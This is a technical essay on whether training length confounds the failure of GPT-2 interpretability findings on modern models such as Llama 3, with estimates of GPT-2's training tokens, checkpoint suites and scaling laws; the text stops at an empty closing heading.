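# Training length as a confound when interpretability findings from GPT-2 fail on modern language models

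## GPT-2 as a test model, and how modern models differ from it

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version, GPT-2 small, became a standard test model for interpretability research, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers still use it, although it is tiny and weak by 2026 standards. Some findings from GPT-2 fail on newer models such as Meta's Llama 3 (2024), and a common explanation is that the newer models have different architectures. But Meta also trained Llama 3 on vastly more text than OpenAI used for GPT-2. Training length is therefore a possible confound, because this difference alone might cause the findings to fail.

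### Inside a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 small has about 124 million of them (the 117 million in OpenAI's paper was a miscount). The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text of $n$ tokens:

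$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

GPT-2 and Llama 3 are both transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this kind of network by way of its residual stream. Each token has one vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, and each layer $l$ adds to it twice:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x^{l-1}), \qquad x^{l} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_{\text{mid}})$$

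The attention part has several heads, each of which copies information from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens into the current token's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part handles one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The intermediate numbers in these calculations are called the model's activations.

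Interpretability researchers look for structure in those sums. Some look for circuits, small sets of heads and MLP layers that suffice for one behaviour. Others look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and most researchers take it to be a direction in the activations. Single activation values rarely line up with single properties, so a common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few learned features. In its basic form it computes

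$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and at the same time penalises large entries in $f$, so that for any one token nearly all entries are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then a candidate feature direction, and there are usually many more columns than $x$ has dimensions.

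### Why GPT-2 small

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, so anyone can read every activation and overwrite it to see what changes. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers and 768 dimensions, so it runs on a single cheap processor. Researchers also wrote software around it, mapped circuits in it and trained SAEs on it, and each result made it an easier choice for the next project.

A model with known circuits is also a good place to test a new method, because comparing the method's results with the known circuit can reveal discrepancies that would otherwise go unnoticed. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 how GPT-2 small, given a sentence about a war that began in 1711, predicts a later year for its end. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict MLP outputs, on the same model and compared their features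 with the MLP neurons that the earlier team had found. Many features favoured later years, but some promoted large numbers with little dependence on the starting year, whereas the neurons tracked it.

Researchers still use GPT-2 as a test model. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it. On a task where the model must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once, GPT-2 small was 94.8% accurate and DistilGPT-2 was 35.2% accurate. The later-year task survived distillation much better, with a head in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 performing the function of a layer-9 head in GPT-2 small. Both circuits were already known, and the study could use published SAEs and TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing activations. It needed only one graphics processor. The study doesn't show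 whether a Llama model would also lose the circuit for the name task if it were distilled in the same way.

### What training consists of

Training starts from random weights. In one optimizer step, the optimizer (the algorithm that changes the weights) takes a batch of text, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that should lower it. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. The learning rate sets the size of the moves. Most runs raise it briefly at the start, then lower it as training proceeds, and this lowering is learning-rate decay. Weight decay is a steady pull of the weights towards zero. In AdamW, a widely used optimizer, one step changes a weight $w$ as follows:

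$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u$ the rescaled gradient and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. Each step, weight decay pulls $w$ towards zero by $\eta\lambda w$, so its total effect depends on the number of steps and the learning-rate schedule. Lengthening a run therefore changes the cumulative weight decay even if $\lambda$ stays the same.

### GPT-2 small beside Llama 3 8B

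The table compares GPT-2 small with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Its main sources are the developers' own papers, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) for GPT-2 and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) for Llama 3. OpenAI left out much of its training recipe. Meta described its recipe in detail for its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, and wrote only that it used similar recipes for the smaller ones. The Llama entries on schedule and precision therefore assume that the 8-billion-parameter model was trained similarly to the largest one.

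| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | | |
| Layers and width | 12 layers, 768 dimensions | 32 layers, 4,096 dimensions |
| Positions | Learned vectors | Rotary |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| MLP nonlinearity | GELU | SwiGLU, gated |
| Biases | Yes | No |
| Input and output embeddings | Tied | Separate |
| Attention | 12 heads, each with its own keys and values | Grouped-query: 32 heads share 8 sets of keys and values |
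| Vocabulary | 50,257 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens; 128,000 in version 3.1 |
| **Training** | | |
| Data | 40 GB of web pages linked from Reddit, without Wikipedia | About 15 trillion tokens: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual |
| Repetition | Number of passes unpublished | Heavy removal of duplicates; number of passes unpublished |
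| Dropout | Unpublished; 0.1 in the first GPT (2018) | None reported |
| Optimizer settings | 512 sequences per batch, hand-tuned learning rate; the rest unpublished | AdamW, peak learning rate 0.0003, cosine decay, then linear decay to zero; weight decay unpublished for the main run |
| Precision | Unpublished | 16-bit arithmetic, with gradients summed in 32 bits |

Several of the architecture rows bear directly on what a researcher would measure. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so position shares the 768 dimensions with everything else. Rotary embeddings instead rotate the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that grows with position, and add nothing to the stream. The two normalisations rescale a vector before each attention or MLP block:

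$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}\odot\gamma$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the vector's $d$ entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ learned, and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. LayerNorm discards one direction of the residual stream, the one along which all entries rise together. RMSNorm keeps it.

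GPT-2's MLP computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\text{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. SwiGLU adds a second projection and multiplies the two, computing $W_{\text{out}}(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{in}}x)$, where SiLU is another smooth version of ReLU. The product can grow large where a single factor would not. Biases are constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. With tied embeddings, the same matrix turns tokens into vectors and turns the final vector back into token scores. In GPT-2 small, this matrix holds about 39 million weights, nearly a third of the model. An attention head compares a query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each token's value to copy. In Llama, four heads share each set of keys and values.

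Among the training rows, dropout sets a random share of activations to zero at each step, which discourages the network from concentrating a function in a few of them. Precision is the number of bits used to store each number. The largest gap, which the data row doesn't show, is in how far the models were trained. Radford and colleagues reported that their models still underfit the training text and were still improving with more training time, while Meta trained its smaller models far beyond the point that makes the best use of computing power.

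### Which row is responsible?

When a finding from GPT-2 fails on Llama 3, the cause could be any of the differences in these rows, model size, or several of them together. Meta describes Llama 3 as a standard transformer, little changed from earlier Llama models, and credits its gains mainly to better data and longer training. That gives some reason to look at the lower half of the table. But Meta is comparing Llama 3 with Llama 2, and only on performance, and two models that perform alike can still differ internally.

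Research on how models recall facts shows how hard the attribution is. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) switched off attention or MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time and checked whether words related to the subject of a sentence still ranked high among the predictions. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and in Llama 3.2 1B, the drop in ranking came from switching off early MLP layers, as older work on GPT models had found. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, switching off early attention layers also caused a substantial drop. The abstract attributes this difference to "architectural variations".

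In the paper's appendix, Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, number of heads, type of attention, tokenizer and vocabulary size. None of these separated the models that behave like GPT-2 XL from those that depend on early attention. Llama 3.2 1B has grouped-query attention, as Qwen does, yet behaves like GPT-2 XL, while Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the same test. The method also affects the results. When the researchers corrupted a module's activations instead of switching it off, the measured effect in Qwen fell by 8% for attention and 84% for the MLP. They suggested that interactions among design choices, training objectives and optimization may explain the differences between models, but they did not test training length.

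Training length does not easily explain the difference either. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B on trillions of tokens, yet its result here is like GPT-2's. Comparing finished models from different developers cannot isolate the cause, because the models differ in nearly every row of the table.

### Models with public checkpoints

Researchers can separate the effect of training length from that of architecture by keeping the architecture fixed and varying the amount of training. They can measure the same property at successive checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved during a training run. OpenAI released only the final checkpoint for each size of GPT-2, but other groups have since published full series from their own training runs.

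The closest substitutes for GPT-2 are replicas from Stanford's Mistral project (unrelated to the French company). *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) describes five runs each of the small and medium sizes, with different random initializations. The replicas were trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's unreleased dataset. They keep GPT-2's architecture, so rotary position embeddings and SwiGLU cannot explain any changes across their checkpoints.

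*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints per model. All sizes were trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens in the same order. The 160-million-parameter model has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, like GPT-2 small, and most of its extra parameters come from untying the embeddings. Unlike GPT-2, it uses rotary positions, has no dropout, and runs its attention and MLP blocks in parallel. It keeps LayerNorm and an ungated MLP, so its architecture is somewhere between GPT-2's and Llama's. A second copy of the suite was trained for about one and a half epochs on the same data with near-duplicates removed, which gives researchers some way to study the effects of repetition. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, for a total of ten random seeds at each of five sizes, so that researchers can distinguish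 effects of training length from random variation between runs.

Findings about a model can depend a good deal on when in training researchers examine it. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* that Pythia's preference for correct word forms levelled off between 1 and 10 billion training tokens, but its word vectors settled only after 100 billion.

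OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a model family with a modern design. The 7-billion-parameter version has the same depth and width as Llama 3 8B and also uses rotary positions, RMSNorm and SwiGLU, with no biases. Unlike Llama 3 8B, it lacks grouped-query attention and normalises the output of each block instead of the input. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, released thousands of checkpoints for the family, and those for the 7B model cover training up to about 4 trillion tokens. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face published in 2025, has checkpoints up to about 11 trillion tokens.

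Comparing checkpoints from one run doesn't fully isolate training length, because the learning rate also changes during the run. In Pythia it falls to a tenth of its peak by the end. The change is sharper in OLMo 2 7B. Walsh and colleagues finished training with a short stage on different, higher-quality data while the learning rate fell to zero. They ran this stage three times and averaged the resulting models. The released model therefore differs from the last checkpoint of the main stage in learning rate, data and averaging, as well as in tokens seen.

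Fewer studies do the opposite, holding training fixed and varying the architecture. Michaelov and colleagues trained a Pythia-style transformer and two networks with quite different architectures, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the three architectures' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher. The runs were short, at 4,000 steps or about 2 billion tokens, and this comparison of outputs doesn't show how similar the networks were internally.

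## How long GPT-2 was trained, and what "short" can mean

Training length can explain why GPT-2 findings fail on Llama 3 only if the two models differ in it. People usually assume that OpenAI trained the GPT-2 models on few tokens per parameter (training tokens processed, including repeats, divided by the number of weights), which may be true of the largest model but is doubtful for GPT-2 small. By one estimate, GPT-2 small was trained on more tokens per parameter than Llama 3 8B. Its training data clearly lacked variety, though, because OpenAI's whole dataset was tiny by modern standards.

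### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives the size of GPT-2's training set, WebText, as 40 GB of text. GPT-2's tokenizer averages about four characters of English per token, so Giles Thomas's *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (2025) estimates that WebText has about 10 billion tokens. OpenWebText, a public recreation of it, has 9.04 billion, so the estimate is probably close.

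With GPT-2's batches of 512 sequences and its context of 1,024 tokens, each optimizer step processed at most

$$512 \times 1{,}024 = 524{,}288 \text{ tokens,}$$

and one pass over WebText took about 19,000 steps. But OpenAI did not publish how many steps it ran. The model card for GPT-2 small, Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, states that OpenAI disclosed neither the training duration nor the exact details of training.

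If $U$ is the number of unique tokens (the training set counted once), $E$ the number of passes and $N$ the number of parameters, then

$$\text{tokens per parameter} = \frac{E\,U}{N}.$$

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and GPT-2 XL about 1.56 billion (OpenAI's paper lists 1,542 million). One pass over the training data gives about 80 tokens per parameter for the small model and 6 for XL. Training for $E$ passes multiplies both ratios by $E$.

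### The missing number of passes

A single pass over the training data would have been unusual in 2019. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) proposed it as a break with common practice, and listed 100 passes for the first GPT and 40 for BERT. For GPT-2 it listed "Not reported (20 or 100)", with 106 or 530 tokens per parameter. Those ratios fit GPT-2 XL and imply totals of roughly 160 or 820 billion tokens. Komatsuzaki did not explain where the 20 and the 100 came from.

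Weights & Biases' *Pretraining a 124-M Parameter GPT-2 Language Model*, an account of an attempt to replicate GPT-2 small, more specifically gives OpenAI's run as 800,000 steps at a batch size of 512, again with no source beside the figure. That would be 419 billion tokens. The article counts this as 60 passes over its own training set, which was smaller than WebText. Over a 10-billion-token dataset it would be 42 passes, the number that Thomas, in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, derived from a replication report and called shaky.

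People often cite 100 billion tokens as GPT-2's training length when they compare their own replications with it. The figure is in neither OpenAI's paper nor its announcement, and OpenAI has published no step count from which to derive it. Its origin is unclear. Ten passes over 10 billion tokens would give this total, but no document gives ten as the number of passes. The figure also doesn't match GPT-3, OpenAI's next model. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that every size of GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

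| Assumed total | Passes over WebText | Tokens per parameter, small | Tokens per parameter, XL | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 | 80 | 6 | Lower limit, if OpenAI used all of WebText |
| 100 billion | 10 | 800 | 64 | Often repeated, no document |
| About 160 billion | 20 | 1,300 | 106 | Komatsuzaki's lower guess |
| 419 billion | 42 | 3,400 | 270 | 800,000 steps, no source given |
| About 820 billion | 100 | 6,600 | 530 | Komatsuzaki's higher guess |

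(Komatsuzaki's ratios imply about 8 billion tokens per pass, so those two rows don't scale exactly with the others.)

The loss that GPT-2 small reaches offers a weak check on these totals. Karpathy's nanoGPT code trains the same architecture on OpenWebText for about 300 billion tokens, which is some 33 passes, and ends at a loss of about 2.85. OpenAI's small weights score about 3.11 on that text as released, and about 2.85 after some further training on it. The shorter replication that Weights & Biases published stopped at almost 90,000 steps, or about 47 billion tokens, with a perplexity of 21.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this corresponds to a loss of 3.07. OpenAI's weights thus look more like the product of a run of several hundred billion tokens than of one with 47 billion. I would not lean on this much, because

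 the runs also differed in learning rate and other settings, and late in training the loss falls so slowly that it barely separates 100 billion tokens from 400 billion.

### What the hardware allows

Computing power offers a second way to estimate how long the largest model was trained. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy said OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 an hour per TPU v3, for a total of about $43,000. TPUs are Google's processors for machine learning, and "a TPU v3" could mean a single chip or the four-chip board that Google rented out as one device.

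The price shows that Karpathy's 32 units at 8 dollars an hour are 32 devices, or 128 chips, although the statement calls them "chips". Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) reports that 8 dollars an hour bought a device with four chips. Synced was correcting a cost estimate for another model, XLNet, that had also confused chips with devices. The correction lowered that estimate from $245,000 to $61,440. Hugging Face reports 256 TPU v3 cores for the larger GPT-2 model, which is also 128 chips at two cores per chip.

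The duration is much less certain. In 2019, a forum user, sharemywin, asked *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?* Another user, tree_of_item, quoted a Reddit comment with the same multiplication, 32 × 24 × 7 × 8 = $43k, followed by a question mark. The week in that comment looks like an assumption made to estimate the price. Karpathy was working at Tesla in 2019, so his later statement may have no better basis.

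Suppose the week is right. The number of training tokens $T$ then follows from the rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

$$T = \frac{\text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds}}{6N}$$

The six has a simple origin, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out. Computing a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much again. Utilization is the share of the peak speed that a run achieves in practice, typically 30 to 50% for large distributed runs. Google's specification for a TPU v3 chip is 123 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. With 128 chips, 30% utilization and 604,800 seconds, the calculation for GPT-2 XL is

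$$T = \frac{128 \times 1.23\times10^{14} \times 0.3 \times 604{,}800}{6 \times 1.56\times10^{9}} \approx 3.1\times10^{11},$$

or about 306 billion tokens. The next table varies the two assumptions, with tokens per parameter in brackets.

| Utilization | If a unit is one chip (32 chips) | If a unit is a four-chip device (128 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 billion (16) | 102 billion (65) |
| 20% | 51 billion (33) | 204 billion (131) |
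| 30% | 76 billion (49) | 306 billion (196) |
| 50% | 127 billion (82) | 509 billion (327) |
| 100% | 255 billion (163) | 1,019 billion (654) |

If the hardware is counted in the right unit, OpenAI could have processed 300 to 500 billion tokens in a week at typical utilization, or 30 to 50 passes over WebText. The unsourced 800,000 steps would need 41% utilization, which is unremarkable. A total of 100 billion tokens would need 10%, which is low but perhaps possible for a large transformer on TPUs in 2019. Taking "32 chips" literally raises that requirement to 39%, so the misread unit makes 100 billion look more plausible than it is. Komatsuzaki's 100 passes would need 80%, which is implausible for a one-week run.

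All these numbers scale with the duration, so a two-week run would double them. They also apply only to GPT-2 XL. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens and may have done the same for GPT-2, but it never confirmed this. The figure for GPT-2 small could still be anywhere from 80 to several thousand tokens per parameter.

### Compute-optimal and overtrained

Whether 80 tokens per parameter is a lot depends on what one compares it with. The usual yardstick comes from the Chinchilla paper, which DeepMind published in 2022. Its researchers trained several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the final loss with

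$$L(N,T) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms are the cost of having too few parameters and too few tokens. A fixed budget of computing power fixes the product $6NT$. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{T^{\beta}}.$$

The fitted exponents were similar, so the best number of training tokens $T$ grows roughly in proportion to the best number of parameters $N$. The ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, and this split of the compute budget is called compute-optimal. A model trained on many more tokens per parameter is called overtrained.

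An overtrained model usually keeps improving, but less than a larger model would have with the same computing power. Developers accept this when the model has to be small, for instance to fit in a phone's memory, as Thomas points out. Overtraining isn't a fault, and it differs from overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal amount of training data is 2.5 billion tokens for GPT-2 small and about 31 billion for GPT-2 XL. One pass over WebText already overtrains the small model by a factor of four but gives XL only a third of its compute-optimal amount, which it reaches during the fourth pass. If OpenAI really trained XL for a week on 128 chips, XL was overtrained too.

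This fits OpenAI's remark that all its models still underfit WebText. Radford and colleagues found similar performance on training text and held-out text, and both improved with model size. A model with 124 million parameters can't memorise 10 billion tokens, so it can be trained far past the compute-optimal point without overfitting.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter shouldn't be taken as fixed, because other experiments gave different optima. In 2019, Komatsuzaki estimated an optimum from single-pass runs with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters on a benchmark of news sentences. The ranges in which each size was the best choice overlapped between 1.8 and 11.5 tokens per parameter, and Komatsuzaki took the geometric mean, about 5. Meta's scaling experiments for Llama 3 pointed to about 40 at the compute budget of its largest model. After one pass over the training data, GPT-2 small is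 above all three estimates, while GPT-2 XL, at 6 tokens per parameter, is above only Komatsuzaki's.

### An attempt to match OpenAI's small weights

If GPT-2 small was overtrained, its behavior might show signs of it. Thomas found one possible sign by accident. He had trained models with the shape of GPT-2 small on FineWeb, a public dataset of web pages, using the compute-optimal 3.2 billion tokens. Some of them predicted held-out FineWeb text better than OpenAI's small weights did. But after he fine-tuned both his models and OpenAI's on examples of instructions and answers, OpenAI's gave consistently better answers, as judged by a language model.

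In July 2026 Thomas tested whether overtraining was the reason. One new model was trained on 6.4 billion different tokens and another on two passes over the original 3.2 billion, so each was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the compute-optimal amount. Thomas predicted in writing beforehand that both models would probably improve on both tests (90% confidence for the loss, 70% for the instruction score) and that both would stay below GPT-2 small on instructions (90%).

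| Model | Tokens per parameter | Loss on held-out FineWeb | Instruction score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's closest earlier model | 20 | 3.419 | 17.5 |
| 6.4 billion different tokens | 40 | 3.325 | 18.8 |
| 3.2 billion tokens, two passes | 40 | 3.326 | 18.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | Unknown, probably at least 80 | 3.500 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 medium | Unknown | 3.231 | 42.9 |

The loss fell clearly, but the instruction scores hardly changed, and the two new models switched ranks when the judge graded the same answers again. The lead over the earlier model shrank from 1.22 points to 0.15 for the model trained on different tokens, and grew from 0.92 to 1.15 for the two-pass model. Another of Thomas's models, trained on only 20 tokens per parameter but without bias terms in part of the attention layers, scored 20.3, higher than both. Thomas called the result inconclusive.

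That seems right, mainly because training only went from 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, which is weak evidence about a model that may have seen 800 or 3,400. The comparison with OpenAI's weights has other confounds. Thomas's models have 163 million parameters because, unlike GPT-2, they don't tie the embeddings, and FineWeb may differ from WebText in ways that affect question answering. Thomas suspected data quality was a partial cause, since several models trained on a more educational selection of FineWeb did better on instructions than their loss would suggest.

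The more informative comparison is between the two new runs, which differ only in whether the second half of training used new text or repeated the old. Their losses differ by 0.0015, which Thomas attributed to noise. Two passes over the same text therefore gave almost the same loss as using new text throughout, though forty passes would give a much higher loss.

### What repetition is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured how quickly repeated text loses its value. The researchers trained models on limited datasets for many passes and fitted an effective amount of data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss:

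$$T_{\text{eff}} = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right), \qquad R^{*} \approx 15.4$$

Here $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass. For small $R$ the formula gives nearly $U(1+R)$, so the first few repeats count almost as much as new text. For large $R$ it levels off at $U(1+R^{*})$, about 16 times the size of the dataset.

For WebText's 10 billion tokens, the formula equates ten passes with about 78 billion fresh tokens and 42 passes with about 153 billion. The limit, however many times the data is repeated, is about 164 billion. These values are rough because the constant comes from other models and other text. By this estimate, even if OpenAI had trained GPT-2 for much longer, it would have ended with at most about half the effective data of the Pythia models, which trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly unrepeated text.

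This formula covers only loss. Repeated text could affect a model's internals differently, for example by making the model more likely to memorize particular passages. A researcher who compares GPT-2 small with a single-pass model at the same number of tokens per parameter therefore matches the length of training but not the variety of the text.

### One model, several lengths

Tokens per parameter, total tokens, unique tokens and optimizer steps are all reasonable measures of how long a model was trained, but they give different results. In the table below, the low end of each GPT-2 range assumes a single pass over the training data, and the high end assumes the unsourced figure of 800,000 steps. A dash means there is no firm figure. The last row is GLM-5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026.

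| Model | Parameters | Total tokens | Unique tokens | Optimizer steps | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 10–419 billion | About 10 billion | 19,000–800,000 | 80–3,400 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 10–419 billion | About 10 billion | 19,000–800,000 | 6–270 |
| Pythia 70M | 70 million | 300 billion | About 300 billion | 143,000 | 4,300 |
| Pythia 12B | 11.8 billion | 300 billion | About 300 billion | 143,000 | 25 |
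| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | At most 15 trillion | – | 1,900 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | At most 15 trillion | – | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | At most 15.6 trillion | About 1.2 million | 39 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 3.1 billion | 11 trillion | At most 11 trillion | About 4.7 million | 3,600 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | At most 28.5 trillion | – | 38 |

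Measured by tokens per parameter, Pythia 70M is the longest-trained model in the table. Its ratio is higher than SmolLM3's and more than twice that of Llama 3 8B, which trained on 50 times as much text. Pythia 12B trained on the same text as Pythia 70M but has one of the lowest ratios. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, yet its ratio is lower than GPT-2 small's would be after a single pass over its training data.

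Ranking the models by total tokens gives a quite different order, with GLM-5 first, the Llama models next, and GPT-2 and Pythia far behind. Llama 3 8B processed at least 36 times as many tokens as GPT-2 small, based on the table's highest estimate for GPT-2 small. The gap in unique tokens is probably larger, perhaps a thousandfold, depending on how often Meta repeated its data.

Counting steps ranks the models differently again, because batch sizes have grown. Each of Pythia's steps processed about 2 million tokens, four times as many as GPT-2's, and Meta raised the batch for its largest Llama model to 16 million. If OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens, a third as many as Pythia, training took about 190,000 steps, more than Pythia's 143,000. The number of steps matters when the property being studied builds up with each update, such as the cumulative pull of weight decay.

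The ratio also depends on which parameters are counted. Nearly three quarters of Pythia 70M's weights are in its input and output embeddings. Leaving those out raises its ratio from 4,300 tokens per parameter to about 16,000, whereas Pythia 12B's hardly changes. For GPT-2 small, leaving out the token and position embeddings raises the ratio from 80 tokens per parameter per pass to about 118. GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only about 40 billion of its 744 billion weights. Counting only those raises its ratio from 38 tokens per parameter to about 710, which would move it from below Llama 3.1 405B to above Llama 3 70B.

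A researcher could avoid these choices by matching models on the loss they reach. Losses per token aren't comparable between GPT-2 and Llama 3, however, because Llama's larger vocabulary packs more text into each token. The usual remedy is to convert the loss into bits per byte of text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

Radford and colleagues reported 1.16 bits per byte for GPT-2 small and 0.93 for GPT-2 XL on enwik8, a sample of Wikipedia. No comparable set of scores exists for all the models in the table. A score on one text also partly reflects how much that text resembles the training data, and OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from WebText, GPT-2's training set. Loss depends on model size as well as training length, so a large model stopped early and a small model trained for a very long time can reach the same loss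 with quite different internals.

Which checkpoint of a modern model matches GPT-2 small in training length depends on how length is measured. If GPT-2 small was trained on 100 billion tokens, the OLMo 2 7B checkpoint with the same total is the one at 100 billion, when OLMo had been trained on only 14 tokens per parameter. Matching GPT-2 small's tokens per parameter would require a checkpoint at nearly 6 trillion tokens, but the OLMo run and its public checkpoints end at about 4 trillion.

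## When training length counts as a confound

GPT-2 and Llama 3 differ in training length on most measures, but that alone doesn't make training length a confound. It must also be able to cause the failure that researchers blame on architecture. The argument that it could has four premises:

1. GPT-2 and the newer model differ in training length.
2. With the architecture held fixed, some property of a model changes with training length.
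3. The change is large over the range of lengths that separates the two models.
4. Whether the finding holds depends on that property.

If all four are true, a failure blamed on architecture may be due to training length. But that wouldn't prove training length is the cause, because architecture could change the same property just as much.

### How each premise could fail

GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B might not differ on the measure of training length that matters. OpenAI may have trained GPT-2 small on as many tokens per parameter as Meta used for Llama 3 8B, but on far fewer unique tokens. Anyone who attributes a failed finding to training length therefore has to say which measure matters and why. Memorisation, for example, should depend on how often a text repeats.

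The property might not change with length at all. A flat line across several finished runs of one architecture would show this.

It might also change only early in training, before the range that separates the two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured how much attention each head in four small Pythia models pays to the previous token. In all four sizes, and in nine random seeds of each, heads that specialise in this appeared after roughly 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. One pass over WebText is 10 billion tokens. GPT-2 and Llama 3 are probably both well past the point where such heads form, so too little training is unlikely to explain why one model would have them and the other would not.

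Finally, the finding might not depend on the property. A researcher can test this by changing only the property in one model and checking whether the finding survives. A plausible cause can fail such a test, as a dispute about scaling laws shows. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan concluded that developers with more computing power should use most of it for larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla paper, concluded that model size and data should grow equally. They suspected that Kaplan's team had erred by using one learning-rate schedule for every training length, and they showed that a mismatched schedule does raise the loss. But Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's law and traced the disagreement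 to three other causes: the computation used by the last layer, the length of the warmup, and optimizer settings that didn't suit each model size.

### Why two released models cannot settle the question

Release date influences both architecture and training length. Developers in 2024 used rotary positions and gated MLPs because others had shown that they worked, and they trained on trillions of tokens because they had the data and the processors. Release date also influences data quality, optimizer settings and model size. (In strict causal terms, release date is the confounder, and training length is one of the paths by which it acts.)

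A small model of the situation shows the difficulty. Let $Y$ measure how well a finding holds, let $A$ be 0 for the old architecture and 1 for the new one, and let $T$ be 0 for short training and 1 for long training:

$$Y = a + bA + cT + dAT$$

GPT-2 has $A = T = 0$ and Llama 3 has $A = T = 1$, so the difference between them is $b + c + d$. Comparing the two models gives only this sum, and any division of it among architecture ($b$), length ($c$) and their combination ($d$) fits equally well. Adding more released models helps little if the newer ones always have both the new architecture and the longer training. Trott similarly complains that existing models are not a representative sample of possible models, because research and commercial interests determine which ones exist. Trott proposes more open models with controlled training regimes.

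### Confounds, interactions and mediators

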